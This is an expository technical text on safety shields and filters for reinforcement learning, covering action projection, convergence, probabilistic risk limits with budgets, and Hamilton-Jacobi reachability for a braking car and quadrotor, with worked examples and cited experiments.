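Suppose an agent can choose any acceleration between −3 and 3, but only values of −1 or below are safe. The shield replaces proposals of −0.5 and 3 with −1. Both earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that −0.5 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this "action aliasing". If the best acceleration is −2, an agent that adjusts its proposals by following the slope of its value estimate can get stuck above −1, because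 the estimate is flat there.

A penalty proportional to the squared correction restores the slope. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.25 for proposing −0.5 and 16 for proposing 3, so the agent can reduce it by proposing actions closer to the safe range. If the weight is too large, however, the agent may learn to avoid corrections even when that makes it worse at its task.

Markgraf and colleagues also compared putting the projection in the environment, where the agent discovers its effect only through experience, with making it the last layer of the policy, where the training algorithm differentiates through it. They prove that both designs have the same optimal value, but aliasing harms them differently. When the projection is in the environment, aliasing flattens the value estimate only to the extent that the estimate is accurate, so an imperfect estimate may keep some slope. The projection's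 derivative towards the boundary is exactly zero, which affects training directly when the projection is part of the policy.

Their experiments covered a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs one definite action per state, the environment design clearly did better on every task except the pendulum. With remedies for aliasing added to both designs, the better policy variant matched or beat the environment design on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. With A2C, which learns action probabilities and a value for each state, the two designs produced identical agents. The environment design is therefore the sensible default, and it requires no changes to the learning algorithm.

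Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacing unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. All three prevented every violation on the drone task, and random replacement earned the most reward on average. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution, and repeated projections to the boundary left the agent with fewer and fewer safe actions. Masking was at a disadvantage because their version for continuous actions could handle only a box-shaped safe range centred in the full range, though they report that masking works well with discrete actions. The ranking may not hold for harder problems, since the two test tasks only required keeping a pendulum or a drone steady.

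### Why learning still converges

The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes an MDP, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome probabilities. A shield seems to violate this, because it executes some choices and replaces others. Alshiekh and colleagues restore the assumption by counting the shield as part of the environment. A state of the new MDP is a pair (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the shield's memory. With a pre-shield, the new MDP lacks the blocked actions. With a post-shield it keeps them, but each blocked action has the outcome of its replacement:

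P′(s′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, shield(s, q, a)).

Any algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on the shielded MDP. Tabular Q-learning does so under its usual conditions, such as trying every action in every state infinitely often. Agents that use neural networks generally have no convergence proof, with or without a shield.

The argument also requires the shield to choose replacements by a fixed rule. The rule may be random, but the probability of each replacement for a given state, memory and proposal must not change over time.

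The agent's input must also include the shield's memory. In the water tank, suppose the level is 50 and the agent picks "close". If the valve has been open for three seconds, it closes and the level stays the same or falls. If it has been open for only one second, the shield keeps it open and the level may rise by up to 2 litres. If the agent observes only the water level, the same state and action therefore have two different sets of outcomes. How often each occurs depends on the agent's earlier choices, so the quantity the agent is estimating changes whenever its policy changes. Adding the valve timer to the agent's input fixes this. The agent doesn't need the shield's memory if the rule concerns single states, such as "never touch a wall", and the current state contains everything the shield needs.

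Convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal policy for the shielded environment, run behind the same shield, earns as much reward as the best safe policy for the original environment. The theorem also covers continuous states. It requires that every run starts in the safe region, and that the shield never changes and blocks only unsafe actions. The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If a coarse model makes the shield block a harmless action that the best policy needs, the agent converges to the best policy that the shield still allows. In the paper's experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, shielded agents had no safety violations during training, and their final reward matched or exceeded that of unshielded agents.

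Changing the shield during training undermines the proof. Suppose engineers discover that the tank's inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second and relax the shield. The old shield kept the valve closed at level 94 even when the agent chose to open it, so the agent's estimate for opening reflects a closed valve. Under the relaxed shield the valve opens, but the outdated estimate can persist if the agent has already reduced its learning rate or stopped exploring.

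One remedy is to include whatever drives the change in the state. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) adds a record of the observations still available to the shield and the remaining safety budget, which makes the shielded environment a single MDP again. Other methods let the shield change during learning. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its shield from a learned model, and the agent can approach the optimal reward as that model improves. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield during Q-learning, and warns that this forces trade-offs between safety and exploration.

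### What the experiments found

The experiments that Alshiekh and colleagues published in 2018 are small by current standards, but they show most of the patterns that later work found. In one experiment, a robot had to visit several coloured regions in a fixed order on a 9 × 9 grid with bombs. Three agents learned this task: an ordinary agent, an agent with large penalties for unsafe actions, and a shielded agent that ranked three actions. Only the unshielded agents broke a safety rule. The ordinary and shielded agents reached the maximum reward, but the agent with large penalties never did.

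The second grid measured 15 × 9 cells, and another robot circled its centre. The shield, which took 0.6 seconds to compute, prevented collisions with that robot and the walls. Of the shielded variants, only the one that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. The others, which submitted a single action or received penalties, settled on a worse path. In principle a penalty shouldn't matter here, because the best safe policy never triggers a correction. The penalty may have changed what the agent tried before it settled on a path, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

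The simulated car used a deep Q-network to steer around a block. It never crashed with a shield and learned faster than it did without one, when it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reported a newer demonstration in 2025, in which a delivery drone had to reach its target in a grid of buildings while a second drone shared the space. The experiment used a pre-shield built on the assumption that the second drone actively tries to collide. The agents were trained using masked PPO with standard settings, and results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded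 agent eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents software that turns a shield into an action mask, also found that an agent shielded against an adversary quickly learned to reach its goal. In another test, on a slippery grid with lava, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

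The large gain in speed is unsurprising because the second drone was the hard part of the delivery task, and the shield handled it. The agent has less to gain from a shield when the safety rule has little to do with what makes the task difficult, as in Seaquest.

### Removing the shield after training

An agent trained behind a shield has never experienced what the shield prevents. Suppose the water-tank agent uses a pre-shield and a table of estimates that start at 0. It is penalized for the energy used each second, so each action it tries soon has a negative estimate. The shield never lets it open the valve at level 95, so the estimate for doing so stays at 0, the highest in that state. If someone removes the shield, a greedy agent at level 95 will open the valve.

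A post-shield can be just as misleading. If the agent credits the actions it proposed, as in the second row of the table, it learns to value accelerating towards the edge as highly as braking. A penalty for corrections discourages unsafe actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain some. They keep the shield active after training with either method. The theorem by Oh and colleagues likewise covers only agents that run behind the shield they trained with.

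Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, measured what happens without it. They trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state, using REINFORCE, a basic method for adjusting action probabilities. Some agents lost the shield suddenly after 1,000 episodes. For others, the shield acted with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The counts are averages over the six tasks for training runs of 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode:

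| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed suddenly still did better than those that never had one, but they broke the rule hundreds of times. Removing the shield gradually worked far better, because the agent occasionally received the penalty for an unsafe action while the shield still blocked most of them. The agent still had to break the rule to learn, and it didn't stop breaking it completely. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when it is too cautious and a violation is unfortunate but not critical. Five violations may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that bumps into padded shelves, but not for one that works next to a drop.

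The opposite mismatch, adding a shield only after training, is safe but can make the agent clumsy. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a shield may force the agent into poor fallback actions, because it steps in only when the agent is about to do something unsafe. The agent may then keep trying the same unsafe action and being corrected, which makes the motion jerky. In tests on a small real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a controller trained without the shield followed its course badly once the shield was active. One trained with the shield and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the course.

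## Limiting the probability of catastrophe instead of ruling it out

On the oily loading platform, where the brakes fail one time in ten, a classical shield never lets a stationary robot move. Suppose the robot starts three cells from the edge, rolls forward one cell and then brakes until it stops. It falls only if the brakes fail three times in a row, which has a probability of one in a thousand. Some operators would accept that risk to move the crates.

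*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument about sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. Assuming that they never fail is too optimistic, but a shield that assumes they always fail leaves the agent nothing useful to do. The compromise is to include the failure probabilities in the model and limit the probability of catastrophe. This makes shielding harder, because the shield observes only the current run, while the probability of catastrophe depends on all the ways the run could have gone.

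### The lowest achievable risk

With probabilities in the model, a state is no longer simply safe or dangerous. It has a number m, the lowest probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from there. For a horizon of h steps, the number follows from a recursion:

```
m_h(s) = 1    if s is catastrophic
m_0(s) = 0    for every other state
m_h(s) = min over actions a of  Σ P(s, a, s′) · m_(h−1)(s′)    otherwise
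```

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The computation starts at h = 0 and works upwards, and its running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

Take the robot with five free cells at speed 3. On a dry platform it can just stop in time. On the oily one, a failed brake leaves its speed unchanged, and the recursion gives these values:

| Steps ahead | Lowest probability of a fall |
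|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.1171 |
| 5 or more | 0.1179 |

Most of the risk comes from the first step. If the brakes fail then, the robot is two cells from the edge at speed 3 and can no longer stop in time. A shield with only a two-step lookahead would estimate the risk at 1%, less than a tenth of the true figure.

For an unlimited horizon, the step counts drop out and m appears on both sides of the equation:

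m(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′).

This equation can have more than one solution. For a robot that stays parked, it may reduce to m(s) = m(s), which any number satisfies. The correct values are the smallest solution. The standard way to compute them is value iteration, which starts from zero and repeats the update, as in the table, so its values approach the true ones from below. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stopping early therefore underestimates the risk. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, so they use interval iteration, which also approaches the true values from above and continues until the two estimates almost meet.

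An unlimited horizon makes sense for a robot that can park and stay safe indefinitely, but not for an agent that faces some unavoidable risk at every step. If that risk is 0.001 per step, the probability of catastrophe is 63% after 1,000 steps and nearly 100% after 10,000, so no policy can keep it below a fixed limit forever. Engineers then choose a finite horizon, such as the mission length or battery life, and the guarantee covers only that period.

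### Threshold shields and relative shields

The simplest probabilistic shield compares each action with a fixed threshold ε. The risk of an action is the probability of catastrophe if the agent takes it now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′).

A threshold shield allows the actions with risk(s, a) ≤ ε. With a finite horizon, m counts the steps that remain after the action. At ε = 0.01, a parked robot may set off if it has at least two free cells ahead. At ε = 0, with an unlimited horizon, the threshold shield reduces to the classical shield.

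A threshold can rule out every action. At five free cells and speed 3, for example, even braking has a risk of 0.118, which exceeds a threshold of 0.01. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for such states, either a preset action (such as braking or landing) or the safest action available.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, avoided this problem by judging each action against the best one available. Their shield allows action a if

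δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

A relative limit is too strict when a state has an action with no risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action that carries some risk. For example, a parked robot can always stay parked safely, so the relative shield keeps it parked, just as the classical shield does. An additive limit avoids this by allowing any action whose risk is at most a fixed margin above the lowest.

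Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, with a horizon of ten steps and a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from observation. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the shielded agent won 7%, and with four it won none, although its scores were still higher than without the shield. The ghosts could encircle Pac-Man, and a ten-step horizon was too short to prevent it.

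### Why local limits do not add up

All of these shields evaluate one action at a time and assume that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses a small example to show what happens when it isn't. An agent passes three points in turn. At each of the first two, it can take a safe detour or a shortcut that leads to catastrophe with probability 0.1. At the third, it has no choice and faces a risk of 0.1.

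Suppose the probability of catastrophe over the whole run must not exceed 0.2, and a threshold shield uses that number as its ε. At the first point, the shortcut has a risk of

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,

because the agent could still take the detour at the second point. The shield allows it. An agent that survives and reaches the second point faces the same sum for the second shortcut, 0.19 again, and the shield allows that too. But an agent that takes both shortcuts runs a risk of 0.1 three times, and its probability of catastrophe is

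1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The shield calculates the risk correctly at both points, but it allows the full 0.2 again at each one. The relative shield with δ = 0.5 also allows both shortcuts, since 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. In longer runs, the total risk can far exceed the limit applied at each step. An agent that takes a risk of 0.01 a hundred times has a 63% chance of catastrophe.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts the gap, arguing that a shield which keeps track of past risks will block an agent because of dangers it has already survived. This argument has some merit. An agent that survived the first shortcut is in exactly the same position as one that took the detour, so it seems odd to allow the next shortcut to only one of them. But a shield that ignores past risks cannot guarantee that at most one run in five will end in catastrophe.

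Jansen and colleagues also acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could lead to a violation with high probability under their shield. They considered a stricter rule, which allows an action only if its risk stays under the limit even when the agent later makes the worst possible choices. This rule guarantees that the limit holds, but it can leave the agent with no allowed action. With a limit of 0.15 in the three-point example, the rule blocks the first shortcut. It also blocks the first detour, because the agent might then take the second shortcut and end up with a risk of 0.19. Yet an agent that takes both detours has a risk of only 0.1.

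### Why no shield can give both guarantees

The classical shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that was already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both when the limit on the probability of catastrophe is strictly between 0 and 1. Their theorem covers every shield of the usual kind, which takes the history of the run and the agent's proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. The shield may use the whole history, and the choices may be random mixtures of actions.

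The proof needs only a coin toss. The coin sends the agent to a left state or a right state, each with probability 0.5. In both states one action is harmless and the other is fatal, meaning that it leads straight to catastrophe. The limit is 0.5. Three policies matter:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of catastrophe | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fatal | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
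| harmless | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose the coin lands left and the agent proposes the fatal action. Blocking that action would interfere with the policy in the top row, which is within the limit, so a shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow it. For the same reason, the shield must allow the fatal action when the coin lands right. But a shield that allows the fatal action on both sides also allows the policy in the bottom row, which makes catastrophe certain.

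The shield would need information about what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The history doesn't contain that information, so more memory or computing power wouldn't help. The example can be adapted to limits other than 0.5. For a limit of 0.1, the coin toss can follow a chance event that happens one time in five. For limits above 0.5, the example can include some probability of catastrophe before the toss.

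The difficulty disappears when the limit is zero. A fatal action on one side then breaks the limit whatever the agent does on the other, so the shield can check each side separately. Merging safe strategies therefore always gave a safe result for classical shields. Under a probabilistic limit, merging the two safe policies in the table produces the unsafe one.

### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

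Since no shield can have both guarantees, Heck and colleagues define one shield for each. The two shields differ in what they assume about the branches the run didn't take.

The optimistic shield is computed as if the agent acts as safely as possible on every other branch. It keeps a tally of the extra risk taken so far. Each choice adds

(probability of getting this far) × (risk of the choice − lowest possible risk here).

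The shield allows a choice as long as the tally stays within the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions.

The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on every other branch. Its tally records caution, so each choice adds

(probability of getting this far) × (highest possible risk here − highest possible risk after the choice).

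It allows a choice only if the tally, including that choice, is at least the highest possible risk at the start minus the limit. Until then, the agent must take the safest actions.

In the three-point example with a limit of 0.2, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour at the first point. Whether this is acceptable depends on what it plans to do at the second point. Its total risk is 0.145 if it will take the detour there and 0.2305 if it will take the shortcut. The optimistic shield allows the coin toss because it adds 0.045 of extra risk, which is within the allowance of 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because it provides only 0.0405 of the required 0.071 of caution.

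If the agent then takes the shortcut at the second point, the optimistic tally rises to at most 0.09, which is still within the allowance. The optimistic shield therefore lets the agent reach a total risk of 0.2305, which exceeds the limit. In the coin-toss example, it allows the fatal action on both sides. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along any single path are ones that some safe policy could have made.

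The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the limit. However, it blocks the fatal action after both outcomes of the coin toss, even though allowing that action after one of them would not exceed the limit.

### Saturated shields

Between these extremes are shields that stay within the limit but cannot allow any further policy without breaking it, which Heck and colleagues call saturated. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. More generally, for any x between 0 and 1, a saturated shield can let the agent take the fatal action with probability up to x on the left and up to 1 − x on the right. None of these shields is more permissive than the rest, since each allows policies that the others block, so someone has to choose how to divide the risk between the branches.

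Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but for environments with loops the proof gives no way to compute one. They therefore work toward one step by step, starting from a shield that allows only the safest actions. They go through a log of the agent's past choices, each stored with the history that led to it. For each choice, they calculate the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If that risk is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from then on. The order of the log matters because allowing a risky but useless choice early can leave too little of the risk limit for a useful one later.

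An offline shield uses a log from earlier runs, and an online shield builds the log while the agent works. The online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, checks it after the episode, and allows it from the next episode if the probability of catastrophe would stay within the limit.

Adding the choice immediately would break the guarantee, though it would be more convenient. Whichever way the coin landed, the shield would check the fatal action on that side, find a worst-case probability of catastrophe of 0.5 and allow it. Each check is correct for the shield in that run, but an agent that always picks the fatal action would reach catastrophe every time. Adding the choice only at the end of the episode keeps the shield the same for both outcomes of the toss.

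### Letting the agent divide its risk

With a saturated shield, the order of the log settles how the risk is divided. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave the division to the agent. They add a risk budget to the state, the probability of catastrophe that the agent may still spend from there. Their construction assumes that the engineers know every transition probability that matters for safety. It works as follows:

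1. Compute u(s), an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk, for every state. For a catastrophic state, u(s) = 1.
2. Set the starting budget to the limit for the whole run.
3. At each step, the agent picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, and declares a budget b(s′) for every state that could come next.
4. The shield accepts the declaration only if no b(s′) is below u(s′), and if the average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most the current budget.
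5. The environment moves to one of the next states, and the agent continues with the budget it declared for that state.

The average budget over all possible runs starts at the limit, and the rule about the average prevents it from rising. A run that has ended in catastrophe has a budget of 1, and every other run has a budget of at least 0, so the average budget is at least the probability that catastrophe has already happened. That probability therefore never exceeds the limit. The lower bound u(s′) stops the agent from declaring a budget so small that no policy could keep to it, and ensures that the agent always has at least one acceptable choice.

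In the three-point example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, it must set aside a budget of 1 for the catastrophe, which has probability 0.1. For the second point it can then declare at most b, where

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b ≤ 0.2, which gives b ≤ 0.111.

The second shortcut requires a budget of 0.19, so the agent can't take it with certainty. But it can choose randomly, taking the shortcut about 12% of the time, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2. If it takes the detour at the first point, it still has 0.2 at the second and may take the shortcut there. The budget therefore makes the choices allowed at a given point depend on the agent's history, which the threshold shield fails to do.

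Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in this extended environment respects the limit, and that with exact values of u the best one achieves as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment. If u is only an upper bound, the reward approaches that optimum as the bound tightens, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to uncertain transition probabilities and makes the stronger claim that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones.

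This sounds like the very combination that Heck and colleagues proved impossible, and the coin toss shows why the results are compatible. Before the toss, the agent has a budget of 0.5 and must declare budgets for the left and the right with

0.5 × b(left) + 0.5 × b(right) ≤ 0.5.

The agent can declare 1 and 0, and then take the fatal action on the left but not on the right. It can also declare 0 and 1, which reverses this, or 0.5 on each side, which lets it take the fatal action half the time on either side. To always take the fatal action on either side, it would have to declare 1 and 1. The average would then be 1, so the shield would reject the declaration before the toss.

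The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. Here the agent must also declare in advance how it divides its risk between branches, which gives the shield the missing information about the branch the run doesn't take. A saturated shield with x on the left and 1 − x on the right corresponds to declaring those two budgets, except that the agent can now choose x. The agent can follow any safe policy, but only if it makes a suitable declaration. An existing agent that outputs only actions can run behind any of Heck and colleagues' shields, but it can't use this one without modification.

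The extended environment is again a single fixed MDP, so ordinary algorithms can learn in it, and the convergence argument for classical shields carries over to tabular versions. An online shield doesn't have this advantage because it changes between episodes. But budgets give the agent more to learn, since its state includes a continuous number and its actions include a declaration for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues expect this to slow convergence.

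They trained PPO agents this way on a media-streaming task, two grids with bombs, two grids where the agent must get past lava, and a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agents stayed within the limits, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, throughout training and nearly always reached the goal in the bomb and lava grids. They learned a little more slowly than unshielded PPO in most tests and much more slowly in the lava grids, where the shortest route was too risky and the agent had to find a longer one. In every test, they earned clearly more reward than two standard methods that only limit average cost. Those methods learned to stay within the limit too, and the training runs lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, so part of the difference may be learning speed. *ProSh* uses a similar budget for expected cost without a known model, but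 its guarantee depends on the accuracy of its learned cost estimates.

The limit on the probability of catastrophe applies to each episode separately, as it does in a constrained MDP where a catastrophe has a cost of 1. The shield, however, enforces the limit from the first episode. To keep the probability of any catastrophe in 10,000 training episodes below 0.01, engineers would have to limit the probability in each episode to about one in a million.

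### What the shields allowed in practice

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on four models. One is a short corridor of slippery cells with a pit. Another is a power-management problem, in which the agent serves as many requests as it can before a battery runs out. The remaining two are drone deliveries, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. They measured the probability of catastrophe over 50 steps and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left alone. These are the results for a "greedy" agent, one trained for reward with no regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of catastrophe, then the share of choices allowed:

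| Model and limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive shield | Online safe shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Corridor, 0.2 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Power management, 0.2 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% |
| Small drone model, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
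| Large drone model, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

Requiring absolute safety can restrict an agent unnecessarily. In the corridor, the greedy agent was acceptable without any shield at a limit of 0.2, yet the classical shield overruled 98% of its choices. The online shield overruled about 6%, most likely because it blocks each new risky choice once before checking it.

In power management, the additive shield failed. It allowed every choice the agent made because each was within the margin, but together those choices produced a 48% chance of catastrophe. The online shield kept that chance to 1.0%, but it allowed only slightly more choices than the classical shield (79% against 77%). When the risk limit is this low, a more sophisticated shield can't allow many more choices.

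The additive shield sometimes did better. In the large drone model, it kept the greedy agent under the limit of 0.2 and allowed 92% of its choices, while the online shield allowed 73%. But the engineers could not have predicted from its construction that it would work there and fail in power management, so they would have had to check the result for each agent.

The shields built on assumptions about other branches did poorly. The pessimistic shield allowed practically the same choices as the classical one in every test. With the optimistic shield, an agent acting at random in the corridor reached a risk of 0.73, about the same as with no shield, even though the limit was 0.05.

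The online figures come from simulation, with at least 20,000 episodes in each of three repetitions, so they have a small statistical error. The figures for the classical, additive and offline shields are exact calculations from the model. Heck and colleagues built the offline shield from a million logged steps, and it reached the same 0.010 in power management while allowing slightly more choices. All the agents had finished training before the test, so these experiments measure how much a shield interferes but not how well an agent would learn with one.

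The safe shields also need more resources. On the small drone model, the online shield handled about 700 queries per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and used more than 400 megabytes of additional memory, compared with less than two. Much of that memory stores histories, so Heck and colleagues tried a version that uses only the current state. In power management with a limit of 0.2, this version allowed 92% of the greedy agent's choices, slightly more than the offline shield with full memory. In the large drone model, it allowed only 16%, no more than the classical shield, while the offline shield allowed 74%.

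## Computing safe regions for continuous motion with known dynamics

The algorithms described so far go through a finite list of states. A car's states can't be listed this way because its position and speed can take any value in a range. Control engineers instead write the motion as equations and compute a safety value for every state. This value is zero or below if the state is safe.

### The safety value of a braking car

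A car drives towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The brakes can reduce the speed by at most b metres per second each second.

A violation function h assigns a number to every state, positive in a catastrophe and zero or below everywhere else. For the car, h = −d is enough. It is −30 with a gap of 30 metres and 0 when the bumper touches the wall, and it would be 3 if the car went 3 metres too far. The safety value is the smallest achievable maximum of h over the future:

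V(s) = min over policies of (max of h(s_t) over all times t from now on).

The most cautious policy is to brake fully at once. The car then stops after v²/(2b) metres, and h is highest at the point where it stops. This gives

V(d, v) = v²/(2b) − d.

At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. A gap of 45 metres has a safety value of −5, so the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. A gap of 35 metres has a value of 5, and this state is dangerous because the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s even with full braking.

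### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Most systems have no simple formula for V, so engineers compute it backwards from the catastrophic states. The backward reachable set contains every state from which even the best control cannot prevent catastrophe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* uses "set" more narrowly for the states that lead to catastrophe exactly at the end of a given period, and "tube" for those that lead to it at any time within the period. Safety analysis needs the tube. If a drone cannot avoid being in a no-fly zone after two seconds but has left it after three, its starting state is in the three-second tube but may not be in the three-second set.

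For the car at 20 m/s, the tube grows with the period as follows:

| Period considered | Gap needed to avoid the wall within it |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 30 m |
| 3 seconds | 37.5 m |
| 4 seconds or more | 40 m |

The car stops after four seconds, so using a longer period doesn't change the result. With a two-second period, a gap of 35 metres looks safe because the crash happens after the period ends.

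The Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes how V changes as the calculation moves back from the end of the period, T. Let ds/dt = f(s, a, w) be the equation of motion, where a is the action and w is a disturbance such as wind. Then

max{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + min over a of max over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) } = 0, with V(s, T) = h(s).

Neither term in the outer braces may be positive, and at least one must be zero. The first term keeps V from falling below the current violation h. In the second, ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. If the worst moment is still ahead, this term is zero because the value stays constant while the controller and the disturbance both act optimally. Over an infinite time horizon, ∂V/∂t drops out.

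The car's formula satisfies the equation. With braking u between 0 and b, the gap changes at rate −v and the speed at rate −u, so

∇V · f = v − (v/b)·u = v(1 − u/b).

Full braking makes this rate zero, the lowest possible. Coasting at 20 m/s uses up 20 metres of margin every second.

The order of the min and the max gives the disturbance an advantage, because at each instant it can depend on the controller's current action, though not on later ones. Like the opponent in a shield's game, the disturbance represents the worst case, so the wind doesn't actually have to react to the pilot.

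Suppose the braking may differ from the command by up to 1 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case the brakes always deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, so V = v²/8 − d and the car needs 50 metres. The required gap grows steeply with the possible error, to 67 metres if the error can reach 2 m/s² and 200 metres if it can reach 4. If it can reach 5, the brakes might not slow the car at all, so no gap is large enough.

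The equation also applies to tasks with a goal. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard tasks, including reaching a target by a deadline while staying within limits, and shows that all five are special cases of one more general task.

### A filter that acts at the boundary

The safety value leads to a simple post-shield, or safety filter:

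executed action = the learner's action if V(s) < 0, and the safest action if V(s) ≥ 0.

The safest action is the one that achieves the minimum in the equation. Inside the region the learner can do anything, because continuous motion cannot leave the region without crossing its boundary. At 20 m/s the car's learner may coast or accelerate until V reaches zero, and then the filter brakes fully. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use this filter with the opposite sign, so positive values are safe. They note that any action that keeps the value from getting worse would be enough, but they apply the safest one because it gains the most margin in case the model is wrong.

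This argument assumes that the filter checks the car's state continuously, but a computer checks it at intervals. Suppose the interval is 0.1 seconds, and at one check the car is moving at 20 m/s with a gap of 41 metres. V is −1, so the learner may coast. At the next check the gap is 39 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 3 m/s despite full braking. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes the same failure, in which an inactive filter lets through an input that it cannot correct one step later.

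To prevent this, the filter must intervene if V *could* rise above zero before the next check. If the learner can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car may travel 2 metres in 0.1 seconds and then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the filter must intervene 43.2 metres from the wall. Sensor and brake delays increase this distance. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore requires enough lead time for both sensing and switching. If full braking starts half a second late, at 30 metres instead of 40, the car hits the wall at 10 m/s, half its original speed.

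### Learning the size of the disturbance

The guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within its bound. Loosening the bound makes this more likely but can leave the learner almost no room to explore. Fisac and colleagues adjust the bound using data collected in flight. They test this on a quadrotor that learns to move up and down, with altitude and vertical speed as its state. The safety problem is similar to the braking car's, with the floor in place of the wall and thrust in place of the brakes.

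Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the measured acceleration with the model's prediction. The difference is a sample of the disturbance in that state.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the samples. This statistical model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every state, usually with less uncertainty near the data.
3. Set the bound in each state to the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which should contain the true disturbance with a probability of 95%.
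4. Solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again with the new bound. This took about two seconds.

If the car's data reduced the braking error from 1 to 0.2 m/s², the gap it needs at 20 m/s would fall from 50 to about 42 metres.

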